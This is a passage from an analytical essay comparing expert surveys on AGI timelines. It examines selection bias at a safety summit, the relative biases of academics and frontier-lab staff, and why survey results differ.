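The clearest recent example of selection comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on threats to humanity's future. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the year in which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, and 59 people let them publish their answers. The median was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest was 2045, still earlier than AI Impacts' 2047.

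An easy definition of AGI can't explain the summit's earlier dates. The summit's definition required AGI to be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing each better and more cheaply than people. GovAI's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a similar threshold but doesn't require machines to be cheaper, and its respondents gave 2060. The summit's definition also includes manual work, which several attendees said had pushed their dates later, in one case by one to three years.

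The year of the survey doesn't explain the difference either. Two months later, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, which should have made the date earlier, but the definition also requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals. Both surveys asked for a year, so the framing of the question can't explain the 17-year gap.

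The most likely explanation is that people who expect AGI late stayed away, as they probably did from the HLAI conference. Researchers who worry mainly about present-day harms such as biased algorithms would also rarely attend. The median attendee put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%. Attendees with earlier forecasts tended to see a higher risk, as you would expect if early forecasts help draw people into the field, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

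Selecting for people who expect AGI soon makes a group look more certain as well as more extreme. It would be remarkable if the middle half of answers from AI researchers in general fell within five years, because their dates are spread over many decades. It's much less surprising among people who mostly chose their work because they expect AGI soon.

The 59 may still be right, since some may have joined the field because they noticed before others how fast AI was improving. Selection in the other direction partly explains AAAI's 76%, because a society whose members have spent decades on logic, planning and robots will attract people who think those things are necessary.

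### The case for academics

Academic researchers have less to gain than AI companies from predicting that AGI will arrive soon. A company that promises AGI within three years may find it easier to raise money. Academics can predict later dates without worrying investors, and AAAI (2025) notes that academia isn't constrained by a duty to shareholders. 80,000 Hours considers published researchers a less biased sample than people who work directly on AGI.

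Academics also remember earlier disappointments. The AAAI report describes several "winters", when interest in AI collapsed after researchers promised too much, and says the field learned from them to avoid speculating about the future.

O'Donovan and colleagues add an argument from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology should be less certain about it than those one step removed. Chief executives are arguably one step removed, since they sell models that other people build. If that's right, the wide spread in researchers' forecasts may reflect their awareness of how much is unknown, and a confident date from a chief executive is a reason for suspicion.

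This argument can also count against academics. AAAI's report acknowledges that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them. A professor who studies a model after its release may be further from the technology than the engineer who trained it. By the same reasoning, the engineers' doubts would be the most informative, but no survey has sampled these engineers well.

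Caution can also bias forecasts, because someone who learned to avoid predictions after earlier ones proved embarrassing may make late predictions instead. According to the AAAI report, even five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system's behaviour with instructions in plain English. In 2022, the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

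### The case for people at frontier labs

Employees of the leading companies see new models months before anyone else. 80,000 Hours judges that the leaders of these companies have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even though they were too optimistic.

The figures from Kaplan and OpenAI illustrate this advantage. Labs had almost never published their pretraining losses before November 2026, and Faisal reports that outsiders had also long overestimated how much computing power the biggest models needed. This error could distort an answer to AAAI's question. If you think a model used ten times more computing power than it did, you will give too much credit to scaling and too little to better methods. You may then conclude that progress will stop when the money runs out.

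These people have a stake in the answer. They joined because they believed in the project, and many own shares. They also aren't professional forecasters. The new data appeared during an argument about policy. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs use pretraining loss to set shared limits on development, and Kaplan's figures support Anthropic's view that loss isn't enough by itself. The numbers may still be accurate, but each company chose what to publish.

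A head start of a few months also helps much less with long-range forecasts. Seeing next spring's model makes it easier to predict next year's benchmark scores, but is little help in predicting when robots will be able to do the physical work that HLMI requires.

According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, even when they work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

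For forecasts of one or two years, the insiders' knowledge probably outweighs their bias, provided you shift their dates a little later. For a date like 2047, neither group has a track record that justifies preferring it. Anonymous answers from a random sample of engineers at the leading labs would help, especially if academics answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to this, but only 3.5% of the industry staff it invited took part.

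### Conflicts that disappear and conflicts that don't

Several apparent conflicts disappear once you look at the questions. Researchers can doubt scaling and still expect AGI in the 2040s. The 2018 attendees' date for 90% of tasks and GovAI's date for HLMI are 17 years apart, mostly because of the question format and the HLAI attendees in the sample. UCL's finding that half of researchers consider AGI inevitable doesn't contradict AAAI's finding either.

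Some of the agreement between surveys also disappears on closer inspection. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is close to AI Impacts' 2047 only because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, its panel gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the late 2050s, about ten years after AI Impacts' date. The definitions also differ, since only AI Impacts' includes physical work. The 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2022 surveys all gave dates of 2060 or 2061, but three of the four came from AI Impacts or GovAI, which shared people and methods. The four surveys' definitions varied so much that you wouldn't expect their dates to match if respondents had read the definitions carefully.

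Researchers also give very different dates depending on which of the two question formats is used. This suggests that many of them don't have a settled date in mind and work one out from the details in the question. The gap between the dates for all tasks and all jobs is probably a similar problem, and surveying different experts wouldn't remove it.

The safety leaders and the typical AI researcher seem to disagree about the world. Selection explains how people with early dates ended up in one room, but it doesn't reconcile 2033 with the late 2050s. The conflict is sharpest for the 22% of attendees who gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If they shared Elena's view that scaling has a 20% chance of being enough, scaling could contribute at most 20 of those 50 percentage points. At least 30 would have to come from the 80% chance that scaling isn't enough, so new methods would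 need at least a 37.5% chance of producing AGI within about four years. Presumably, most of these attendees have more faith in current approaches than Elena does, or count more methods as current.

Experts can also disagree widely about a question that is hard to misunderstand. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at around 30%. They all had the same question and background information, so they must have had different expectations about AI.
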